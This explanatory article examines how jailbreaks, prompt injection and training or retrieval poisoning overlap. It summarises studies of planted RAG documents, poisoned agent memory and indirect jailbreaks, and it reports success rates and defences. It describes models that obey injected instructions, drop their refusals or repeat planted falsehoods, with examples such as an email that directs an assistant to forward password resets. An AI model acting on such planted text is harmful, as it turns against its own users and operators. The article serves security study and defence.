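# Language model attacks that are part jailbreak, part prompt injection and part poisoning

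## The three categories and what each one assumes

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A company first trains it on a very large body of writing. People then type requests to it, and the software around it adds further material to its input. Attackers mostly alter either the training text or the input.

Surveys usually sort attacks on language models into three groups. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names jailbreak attacks, prompt injection attacks, and poisoning and backdoor attacks as the three major threats. These categories separate textbook cases but not a fair number of others, because each is defined by a different property of an attack.

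### How text reaches a model

The provider first trains the model by collecting text and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts that text well. The programmer Simon Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026), quotes the sources that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed for two of its 2025 models: public internet text, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Many people outside the company therefore write text that helps shape the model.

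Fine-tuning changes the behaviour of a working model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Providers use it, among other things, for safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. In one common method, people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that these judgements vary and contain errors. Anthropic also has the model critique and revise its own responses against a written set of principles (Fortune, 2026). Both methods give the model a strong tendency to refuse, but neither guarantees that it will. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors", and jailbreaks exploit the gaps in that coverage.

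Once the model is in use, software assembles its input from several pieces. A system prompt holds standing instructions, for example that the model should answer questions only about one shop's products. The user's message follows. Many systems also add retrieved documents and the results of tools, which are programs the model can call, for example to search the web or open a mailbox. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks these pieces by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the instructions of the business that built the application, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless OpenAI, the business or the user has said otherwise.

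That ranking describes how the model ought to behave. The model receives all the text as one long sequence, with labels marking who wrote what, and only its training makes it follow the labels. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison reported in June 2026, found that a passage's style could influence the model more than its label. When they lightly rewrote attack texts so that they no longer sounded like the role they imitated, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that got the attacker's result) fell from 61% to 10%.

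Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a model answer from material that was never in its training data. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question, then sends the model a single prompt containing both the passages and the question. *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of Willison's posts, describes a developer who built such a system on the documentation of one of Willison's own programs. When someone asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The release notes contained a sample request to play a gerbil. The search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, so it always returns something, even when the match is poor. In this case it added the gerbil passage to the prompt, and the model followed the sample request.

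### The parties

Five parties recur in descriptions of attacks. The provider trains the model and sets its fixed rules. The deploying company builds a product on the model; OpenAI's documents call this company the developer, and Anthropic calls it the operator. The user types the requests. Data contributors write or label training text, knowingly or not. Outsiders are everyone else, including people who send emails that an assistant reads and people whom someone hurts with the help of a model's bad advice.

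One person can hold several of these roles. A programmer who builds a chatbot for private use is both the deploying company and the user, and OpenAI notes that a model accessed through its API cannot detect whether there is a separate user. The table lists the roles alongside the places where text enters.

| Where text enters | When the model meets it | Who writes it | Rank under OpenAI's rules |
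|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before release | Data contributors, the provider | No rank; it shapes the model itself |
| Fine-tuning data | Before release, or later if the provider sells fine-tuning | The provider and its contractors, or a customer | No rank; it shapes the model itself |
| System prompt | In every conversation | The provider or the deploying company | Above the user |
| User message | At each request | The user | Below the deploying company |
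| Retrieved documents | When a search returns them | Anyone who can add to the collection | None |
| Tool results | When the model calls a tool | A program, often passing on outsiders' text | None |

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or its provider's rules forbid. In a typical case, a user asks a chatbot with no system prompt for something dangerous, and it refuses. The user then puts the same request inside a sentimental story about a late grandmother, and the model complies. The attacker is the user, and nobody has tampered with the model or planted text in the material it reads. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training that aims to obtain content the model was trained to refuse.

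Calling an attack a jailbreak assumes that a rule exists and that people can agree on when the model has broken it. Many of a model's default behaviors can be changed on request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks to be insulted for fun, which should normally override the default against abuse, so a model that obliges has not been jailbroken. When the rule is vague, people can disagree about whether something is a jailbreak at all. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, said that Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems and had then agreed to fix it. Willison quotes her as saying that the model was working as intended.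 The two sides disagreed mainly about whether any rule prohibited what the model had done.

### Prompt injections

Prompt injection is untrusted text, placed in the same input as trusted instructions, that the model obeys as if it were an instruction. Willison named it in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program adds a visitor's text to its own commands. Willison did not discover the attack, which Riley Goodside had already publicised. Willison repeats the standard example, a translation app, in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). The developer writes an instruction to translate the following text into French, and the app appends the user's text. When the user asks for a pirate poem, the app returns one instead of translating the request.

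The poem is harmless and breaks no safety rule, but the application has failed to keep the developer's words separate from the user's. The consequences of this failure are worse when the application can do more. Willison's other example is an email assistant with access to its owner's mailbox. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to find password-reset emails and forward them. If the assistant obeys, it helps the stranger steal from its owner.

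Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data the model reads along the way, such as retrieved documents and tool results. In an injection, the attacker places text x somewhere in that input, and the model treats x as an instruction with high authority, so its response violates the policy in s or the user's original intent in u. The injection is direct if x is in u, as in the translation app, and indirect if x is in one of the pieces of d, as in the stranger's email. An attacker using indirect injection doesn't need an account with the service, only a way to put text where the model will read it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

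The term "prompt injection" assumes that an input contains text from at least two authors and that the model should obey one over the other. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. The gerbil example passes, although the writer of the release notes meant no harm, and the grandmother story does not. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack categories and benchmarks, uses the term more narrowly, only for instructions that come in through external sources such as web pages, files and tool descriptions. That definition excludes the translation app, although most people learn the term from that example.

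### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The effect can be general, such as a slant in everything the model writes about a company. It can also be a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats backdoors as a special case of poisoning.

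In a simple case, an outsider publishes web pages that pair a rare phrase with nonsense. A provider's crawler gathers the pages, and the model trains on them. The finished model behaves normally in testing because no tester uses the phrase, but it produces nonsense for anyone whose text contains it. A few hundred malicious documents can be enough to create a backdoor, according to Help Net Security, while defending against them takes far more work.

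Calling an attack "poisoning" assumes that training ends before use begins, and that the attacker acts during training while the damage appears during use. The label applies whatever behaviour the attacker plants. A poisoned model might produce nonsense, leak data or drop its refusals, either for the attacker, who knows the trigger, or for an innocent user who triggers it by accident.

### The confusion over two of the names

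"Poisoning" mostly kept its meaning, but people began confusing "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" almost at once. In a March 2024 post, Willison complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and doubted that anyone could still correct the habit. Willison thought the distinction mattered because the two attacks carry different risks. A jailbreak usually caused embarrassment, such as a screenshot of a chatbot saying something awful, and its theoretical worst case was real help to a criminal. Prompt injection targets applications, and lets an attacker do whatever the application can do. A company that bought a prompt injection detector trained on jailbreaks might find that it blocked jailbreaks like the grandmother story but missed injections that steal email.

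A month before that post, the prominent researcher Sander Schulhoff had already abandoned his own definition of prompt injection. Schulhoff had run HackAPrompt, a public competition in which over 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 adversarial prompts (*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). He had always taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking it, usually in a chatbot, into breaking a company's terms of service, which made every jailbreak an injection. Then Goodside posted a new attack that used invisible text, and another well-known experimenter questioned whether it counted as injection. Willison joined the argument to reject the definition that the experimenter had borrowed from a security company. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), Schulhoff credits Willison's comment with changing his mind. He also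 explains how he arrived at his old definition. He had read hundreds of papers and posts, found that they conflated the terms or contradicted one another, and "made one up" from what looked like consensus.

The new version defines prompt injection as overriding a prompt's original instructions with untrusted input, and attributes it to the architecture, since models cannot tell a developer's instructions from a user's. It defines jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. That is still too broad, because it also covers a translation app prompted into reciting pirate verse. The later rewrite, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), limits jailbreaking to models that have no developer instructions. That is too narrow, because most commercial chatbots have a system prompt and people jailbreak them anyway. Schulhoff was right to stop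 treating one category as a subset of the other, but the replacement definitions are wrong to try to make the two mutually exclusive.

### Three names for three properties

Damianakis and Psounis say more exactly that the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. The grandmother story is a jailbreak, and if the chatbot has no system prompt, the story overrides nobody's instructions. Other attacks do both, and Willison concedes the overlap under the heading "There's a lot of overlap". Some safety rules are in the model's weights, but many chat products put others in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt by injection has also jailbroken the product.

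The categories overlap because each name describes a different aspect of an attack. "Jailbreak" refers to the rule the attacker got the model to break, "injection" to the channel the attack came through, and "poisoning" to the stage at which the attacker acted. An attack has all three aspects, so two or all three names can apply to it without contradiction. The overlap is a problem only when each attack must have a single label.

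Researchers disagree about how to classify these attacks. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, counts backdoors planted in training as jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists "Data Poisoning Attacks" as one of seven families of prompt-based jailbreak, though elsewhere the term means tampering with a training set. Willison faulted a report by NIST, the US standards agency, for classifying jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* concedes that attacks generated by the same automated method might be jailbreaks or prompt injections. The classifications differ because each work treats one property of an attack as the main one and the others as secondary, not because any of them misreads the attacks.

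### What a clean taxonomy needs

A clean taxonomy divides its subject by one principle and puts every item in exactly one class. The usual division into jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning defines each category by a different principle, so the categories overlap.

Damianakis and Psounis sort prompt injections by a single principle, how the attacker's text is built to subvert the model, and they argue for six classes that do not overlap. To do this, they set aside how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the text, and they leave out jailbreaks that override no instructions. They present the completeness of the six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. A single real attack still often falls under several classes, because attackers combine techniques.

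Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. They record several facts about each attack separately, including the stage at which it occurs and the attacker's access. In their view, "poisoning" alone gives a defender too little information, since the poisoned object may be training data, a retrieval collection, a tool description or a stored memory. "Prompt injection" has the same problem, because the text may come from the user, a retrieved document, memory or a tool.

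Four kinds of attack are the hardest to fit into a single category. An attacker can plant a document in the collection that a RAG system searches, which corrupts data as poisoning does but reaches the model through the prompt rather than through training. A web page or email can carry text that makes the model drop its safety rules, so the attack arrives as a prompt injection and has the effect of a jailbreak. A customer can use a provider's fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals, which gets the result of a jailbreak through training data, without any trick in the prompt. Finally, a string of characters added to a forbidden request can make a model comply either because someone planted the string as a backdoor trigger or because an automated search found that it works on a model nobody had tampered with. Someone who sees only the string and the answer may be unable to tell which.

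## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

A RAG system answers from a collection of documents, so anyone who can add to the collection may be able to change the answers. Later work builds on the form of this attack presented in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's running example, an attacker adds a few false passages to the collection. When a user asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is, the system retrieves those passages and answers "Tim Cook". The user's question is ordinary, and nobody has tampered with the model.

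How an attacker plants a document depends on where the collection comes from. If the operator gathers documents from the open web, an attacker can edit Wikipedia articles, publish fake news or set up a website. Planting a document in a company's private files requires an insider. The harm usually falls on the user, who may act on the wrong answer, but it can reach people who never used the system. One example from Zou and colleagues is a planted claim that a company is facing bankruptcy.

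### From the collection to the answer

The retriever, the part of the system that searches, turns the question Q and every text T in the collection D into vectors. These are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then scores each text by its similarity to the question:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the vectors, and Sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores, written E(Q; D), and the model's answer is LLM(Q; E(Q; D)).

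The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each. The attacker's task is to find a set of texts Γ which, once added to the collection, makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate over the target questions. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from it. A planted text must score well enough to be among the k texts, or it never reaches the model. It must also steer the answer, which they test by checking whether the model would give the attacker's answer with the planted text as its only context.

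A poisoned document must both be retrieved and lead the model to the attacker's answer. An earlier attack used strings of random characters that the retriever scored highly. On one set of questions, these strings made up 99% of the retrieved texts but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, because they contained no answer for the model to repeat. Plain false statements did contain one, but the retriever picked only about half of them, and they succeeded on 69% of the questions.

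### The 2024 experiment

Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, each with its own collection of texts: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5,233,329, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 from the web). They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts at a time. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

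The attacker in these tests could neither read the collection nor query the model. In the harder setting, where the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever, the attack with PaLM 2 succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. When the attacker had the retriever's parameters, the success rate on Natural Questions was also 97%.

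The scoring was slightly generous because it counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 replied that John Williams had in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber had in this one, which counted as a success. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

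The attack was also precise. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved the planted texts for 0.3%, and none of its answers changed. An operator who spot-checked the system would have seen nothing wrong. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. Against an agent that searched in several steps, it succeeded on 52% to 72% of the questions.

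### Whether planted texts must outnumber true ones

Because the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, the model usually saw only planted texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. They checked 50 Natural Questions items and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the right answer. Five planted texts therefore outnumber the correct ones, but planting that many takes more effort and is easier to notice.

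The objection is fair to the 97% figure but overstated, because planting a majority of the retrieved texts helps the attacker a good deal but isn't necessary. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The attack succeeded on 48% of the Natural Questions targets with one planted text, 76% with two, and 84% with three. The objectors' own results also show this. When Zhang and colleagues allowed PoisonedRAG a single text per question, it succeeded on 52% to 69% of the targets, depending on which of four GPT models answered.

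Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one text per question and reached 85% to 97% on the same data. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 61% to 91% with one document per question, but its test was much easier for the attacker. The Natural Questions collection it searched had 115 to 127 clean passages, compared with 2.7 million in the 2024 experiment, and the models were small and open. The ToxicRAG figures are better evidence about whether a model accepts a false document than about whether a retriever will find it.

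A single false text can mislead a model even when the model has also read several true ones. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article at the top of the search results in an artificial internet for testing agents. GPT-4o typically read it, stopped searching and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes went on to read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false article's figure.

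### Newer models and newer defences

The 97% result came from models that have long since been replaced, in a system with no filtering. Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate text and reorders the list before it reaches the main model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that an ordinary reranker, trained only on harmless text, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 73% to 35% with the open model Llama 3 8B. They then designed a stronger attack that holds up against rerankers, so the success rate can exceed 35% even when a system uses one.

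Texts planted to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another, and *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to filter them out. The defence retrieves twice as many texts as usual, drops near-copies, groups the rest by similarity and deletes the most suspicious tight group. With GPT-4o and five planted texts per question, it reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 40% to 0%. With GPT-5, the attack success rate under the defence ranged from 0% to 13% across three attacks and three sets of questions.

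However, the defence deletes a group of documents only if the group has at least three members, so it misses a lone planted document of the CorruptRAG kind. Jiao and colleagues concede that it weakens when few planted texts are retrieved. An attacker who knew how the defence worked still succeeded 23% of the time. The defence can also discard good evidence. For example, when several legitimate documents made the same point in different words, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

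Agents that search the open web are harder to protect because nobody vets the documents they find. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that run many searches and write a long report. They planted documents in the material the agents could find. These documents supported a false conclusion but contained no instructions. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion when no document was planted. One planted document raised the rate to 54.7%, averaged over six combinations of software and model, and further documents added little. The number of documents mattered more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, where the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

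The models behind these agents could recognize the documents as misleading when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all identified as misleading, and three of those five powered the agents that adopted the documents' conclusions. Timing seems to partly explain why the agents were still misled. A document that arrived before the research began swayed 40.5% of reports, while one that arrived just before the writing, when the agent had no searching left to do, swayed 85.5%. Telling the agent to verify its evidence, or having a second agent check the finished report, lowered the rate but not to zero.

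Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, ran a similar test with shopping advice. They invented brands, planted pages praising them among 72,039 real ones, and measured how often an agent that had come across a fake brand recommended it. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fake brand in 30% of cases when the page only asserted its claim, and in 52% when the page also displayed ratings, certificates and other apparent support. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranged from 33% to 48%. A prompt warning about poisoned pages lowered Claude's rate to between 17% and 33% but barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's.

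The same thing has happened outside the laboratory. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews and rankings of it online. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Such recommendations could harm buyers, and they also harm the makers of real trackers that are pushed off the list.

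### False statements and planted instructions

Zou and colleagues argue that their attack is not prompt injection because it plants false knowledge rather than instructions. They add that prompt injection performs worse because it does not account for the retriever, and that detectors easily find injected instructions.

PoisonedRAG's higher success rate doesn't show that it is a different kind of attack from prompt injection, because a success rate measures only how well an attack works. Its advantage was also inconsistent. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 62% for planted texts that simply ordered the model to give the wrong answer, but those texts succeeded on 93% of the HotpotQA targets. When Zhang and colleagues allowed one text per question, the planted order beat PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with all four models.

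The distinction between an order and a statement is better founded. A passage saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI contains no instruction for the model to obey. The 2024 experiment used a system prompt instructing the model to answer from the retrieved texts, so a model that repeated the passage was doing what the developer had asked but had misjudged the evidence. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, the planted text is in d and defeats the user's intent in u, as an indirect injection does, but the model never treats it as an instruction with authority.

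This difference affects how defences perform. Zhang and colleagues had a language model inspect texts for injected instructions. Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of planted text with and without a reranker, using Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. The table combines both sets of results. CorruptRAG appears twice because one version has fixed wording and the other is rewritten by a language model as ordinary prose.

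| Planted text | Gives an order? | Share the detector caught | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Yes | 95% | 67% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | Not openly | 10% | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Not openly | 10% | 85% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG | No | Not tested | 73% | 35% |
| Plain false statement | No | Not tested | 37% | 28% |

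The detector results support Zou and colleagues' point that a company that screens its documents for hidden commands will miss most false statements. The reranker results are less clear evidence for this. The fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG got past the detector, but the reranker stopped nearly all of it. Rerankers judge how coherently a text answers the question, so they remove clumsy texts whether or not they contain a command. Fluent false texts survive, probably because they read like good answers.

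CorruptRAG's text is close to the line between a false claim and an instruction. It makes a false claim about the world and also falsely claims that the competing documents are wrong. Zhang and colleagues take the detector's failure to flag this text as direct evidence that it is not an instruction, but the failure is at least as much evidence about the detector's limits. A passage that labels other sources as wrong is phrased as a statement, but it works by directing how the model handles the rest of its input.

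An attacker can also combine both methods. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants passages in the collection and also tampers with the user's question on its way to the system, for instance through a compromised plug-in. The added words draw the search towards the planted passages and tell the model to answer a different question. The attacker does not need to know the user's question in advance, and the attack changes no weights. The combination succeeded 98% of the time on average, against 46% for the added words alone. Neither "injection" nor "poisoning" alone covers both the tampered question and the planted passages. The attack also fits poorly into the split between direct and indirect injection, since the injected words arrive inside the user's message although the user never wrote them.

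### Refusals and training data

The argument against calling the attack a jailbreak is that the two have different goals, as Zou and colleagues point out. Their target questions are harmless, and the model would have answered them anyway. Lu and colleagues say the same of ToxicRAG. Naming the wrong chief executive, for example, breaks no safety rule. This argument covers the attacks in these experiments but not every planted document, because a retrieved text can also contain words that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies such documents separately, as indirect attacks.

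Zou and colleagues point out that their attack poisons neither the model's training set nor the retriever's. The attacker can therefore target a system built on a model from Google or Meta without any access to how those companies train. The attack can start working as soon as the operator adds the poisoned document to the collection. Most defences against training-data poisoning don't help, because they check the training set for tampering. The damage is also easier to repair. Once the operator deletes the planted texts, the next search returns genuine ones, whereas a model that had learned the falsehood in training would keep repeating it.

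Many researchers nonetheless call the attack poisoning. Mu and colleagues classify it as "data poisoning" but note that the attacker does not need to touch the model's weights. Lu and colleagues use "conventional data poisoning" for attacks on training sets and "knowledge poisoning" for attacks on document collections. The shared name has some basis, because in both cases the attacker corrupts stored data in advance and then waits. The 2024 attack also resembles a backdoor in its precision, with the target question serving as the trigger. Some later attacks on RAG systems, which Yang and colleagues call "trigger-based", resemble one more closely. In these, the system uses the planted document whenever a particular pattern appears in a question, whatever the user wanted to know. From outside, the system behaves as if its model had a backdoor, although nobody has tampered with the model.

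Deleting a poisoned passage works only if every copy is deleted. Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia snapshot from 20 December 2018 for their test with 21 million passages. If such a snapshot captures a false edit, the falsehood stays in the chatbot's collection even after Wikipedia's editors correct the live article. The operator has to find the passage and delete it from that collection.

### Text planted in an agent's memory

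Some agents have a long-term memory: they save notes during one session and search them in later ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes malicious memory content as knowledge poisoning, together with planted files and documents, because it can persist across queries or sessions. The mechanism supports this classification, since the system retrieves relevant notes and passes them to the model without changing its weights.

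Someone who poisons a document collection writes the poisoned document, but an agent often writes its own notes, so the attacker may only need the agent to read a false page and save the gist. The claim then reappears as the agent's own finding, and a filter that treats web pages as untrusted may let it through. Zhu and colleagues saw this happen within a single task. One of their agents condensed what it read into a working memory, and its logs showed that it recalled misleading evidence from early searches and reused it in the final report.

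Copying also makes the damage harder to undo. Taking down the web page doesn't remove the note, and the agent may have written further notes that rely on it. If agents talk to one another, the claim can spread to other agents. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) models this with one agent that spreads fabricated claims among five honest ones, and compares conversation, private memory and web search as separate channels.

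A note in an agent's memory can contain a false statement or an instruction. A false statement works like a poisoned document in a very small collection. If the memory is private, it misleads only one user, while a poisoned document in a shared collection misleads everyone who asks the target question. A stored instruction, such as one to forward the owner's invoices to a stranger, is a delayed prompt injection that the agent reads in one session and obeys in another. The term "memory poisoning" covers both because it refers only to where the text is stored. The difference still matters to defenders because a detector built to find commands may catch the instruction but is unlikely to catch the false statement.

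### Pages for retrieval now and training later

A system with web search may fetch a public web page today, and a provider's crawler may collect the same page as training text for a later model, so one malicious edit could serve either a retrieval attack or a training-data poisoning attack. Research on the two kinds of attack already overlaps. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents to show that planting documents is realistic. The estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), a study of training-data poisoning by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.

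The edit's effect depends on whether it reaches the model through retrieval or training. Through retrieval, one page can be enough, as the tests on research agents found, and it can act within days. It affects only people who use systems that search and whose questions bring up the page. Through training, the effect has to wait for a new model, and a single page is a tiny part of the training data. The backdoors described earlier took a few hundred documents that paired a rare phrase with nonsense, and teaching a model that link is presumably easier than overturning a fact that thousands of other pages state correctly. If the model did learn the falsehood, it would reach everyone who used the model, including people who had switched web search off. Correcting the page would stop the retrieval attack once search systems had updated their copies, but it would not fix a model that had already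 trained on the old version.

Whether the page counts as data poisoning in the strict sense depends on how each system uses it, not on its content, and the attacker may not know or care which use a system makes of it. If a chatbot retrieves the page in a web search and its model was also trained on the page, it would be under both attacks at once. Deleting the page would stop the retrieval, but the model could still give the false answer because of its training.

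## Injected content that carries a jailbreak

Planted text can carry a jailbreak as well as mislead a model about facts. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to add directions for making a weapon, along with text meant to overcome the model's refusal.

### Why the model has to fail twice

The attack succeeds only if the model obeys text that has no authority and then does something it should refuse even when its own user asks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares these two failures to stages of a conventional computer break-in. Prompt injection is "initial access", which gets the attacker's text into the model's input. Jailbreaking is "privilege escalation", in which an intruder who is already inside gains powers that the system was withholding. Since a language model has no administrator account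 to take over, the withheld powers are things that it can do but has been trained, or told in its system prompt, not to do.

Many injections need no jailbreak. An email assistant would readily forward messages for its owner, so an injected instruction to forward them to a stranger may never trigger its safety training. Brodt and colleagues write that initial access may be enough if the injected instruction asks for something the model would do under ordinary conditions. The planted text needs to carry a jailbreak only if the model would have refused the same instruction from the user.

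The comparison with a break-in is less exact about where each stage ends. Brodt and colleagues end the injection stage as soon as the attacker's text is in the model's input, whether or not the model obeys it. They have no separate stage for when the model starts to treat the text as an instruction, which is what most defences against injection try to prevent. They also count breaking a system prompt's restrictions as jailbreaking, so a support bot that recommends a competitor against its instructions would count as jailbroken, although it has broken no safety rule.

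### Pandora and Poisoned LangChain

Two teams tried the combination in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. In February, *PANDORA* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked GPTs, the custom chatbots that OpenAI's customers build by writing instructions and uploading files. The researchers built four, one each for adult content, harmful and abusive content, privacy violations and illegal content. The uploaded files held forbidden material that the researchers had collected from the web or generated with an uncensored model. They repeatedly asked each chatbot ten questions and judged the answers by hand.

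The chatbots produced the forbidden content in 64.3% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. When the researchers asked ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, the rates were 3.0% and 1.0%. GPT-4's rate was highest for privacy violations (56%) and lowest for adult content (19%).

In *Poisoned LangChain* (June 2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked a RAG system built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to document collections. They tested five models from Chinese companies and Meta's Llama 2. The planted documents contained forbidden material and instructions to reproduce it, and everyday words in a question could make the system retrieve them. The researchers prepared ten items in each of three categories and ran 20 rounds. The table gives the average success rates over the six models.

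| Forbidden category | Question asked directly | Question asked with the planted collection |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to dangerous behaviour | 15.4% | 88.6% |
| Misuse of chemicals | 12.3% | 79.0% |
| Illegal discrimination | 6.0% | 82.7% |

Both studies make the attack look somewhat stronger than it was. They compared planted documents with a direct question that contained no jailbreak, so the results show that the documents work better than asking directly, but not that they work better than an ordinary jailbreak. The documents also supplied much of the forbidden content. A person gains little by uploading a forbidden text and getting a paraphrase back, although Deng and colleagues designed their chatbots to add to the material as well as rephrase it.

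Deng and colleagues wrote of "indirect jailbreak attacks" four months before Wang and colleagues claimed to be the first to propose the concept of "indirect jailbreak". Wang and colleagues' paper gave the name prominence. In their March 2026 review of RAG security, Mu and colleagues credit Pandora with first demonstrating the attack.

The review lists indirect jailbreak and indirect prompt injection as two forms of indirect attack. An indirect prompt injection diverts the model from the user's request to the attacker's task, while an indirect jailbreak gets past the model's safety training. Both arrive in retrieved documents, so the review distinguishes them by effect. The categories overlap even within the review, because one of its examples of indirect prompt injection makes a model violate its safety guidelines. This overlap is to be expected if a single document can have both effects.

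### Who plants the document

Wang and colleagues warn that an unsuspecting user, perhaps a child, could ask an innocent question and act on the dangerous advice that comes back. In their experiment, however, they queried a malicious collection that they had built themselves, and they leave the poisoning of someone else's collection to future work. Deng and colleagues also built their own chatbots, although they point out that other people could use such a chatbot once it existed. Both experiments therefore tested people who plant documents to get forbidden output, rather than outsiders who plant them for somebody else to find.

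When users supply the document themselves, the attack is close to an ordinary jailbreak, because uploading a file is another way to control the model's input. The user gets what they wanted, so the harm falls on the provider, whose rules the output breaks, and on anyone the user later hurts.

This version probably doesn't involve an injection. OpenAI's rules allow a user to tell the model to follow instructions in a document. A model that follows those instructions has complied with the ranking of authority, and only its safety training has failed. The builder of a custom chatbot has more authority than its users, so Pandora's files came from someone whose instructions the model was supposed to follow within OpenAI's limits.

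When an outsider plants the document, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as Brodt and colleagues say of indirect injection generally. The user has asked for nothing forbidden and may be harmed by acting on the answer. The company running the application has also given its customer something it never meant to offer. The outsider faces a harder task than a user who uploads a file, because the text must get into a collection that someone else controls and then, as with PoisonedRAG, rank above genuine documents. The 2024 success rates don't account for either step.

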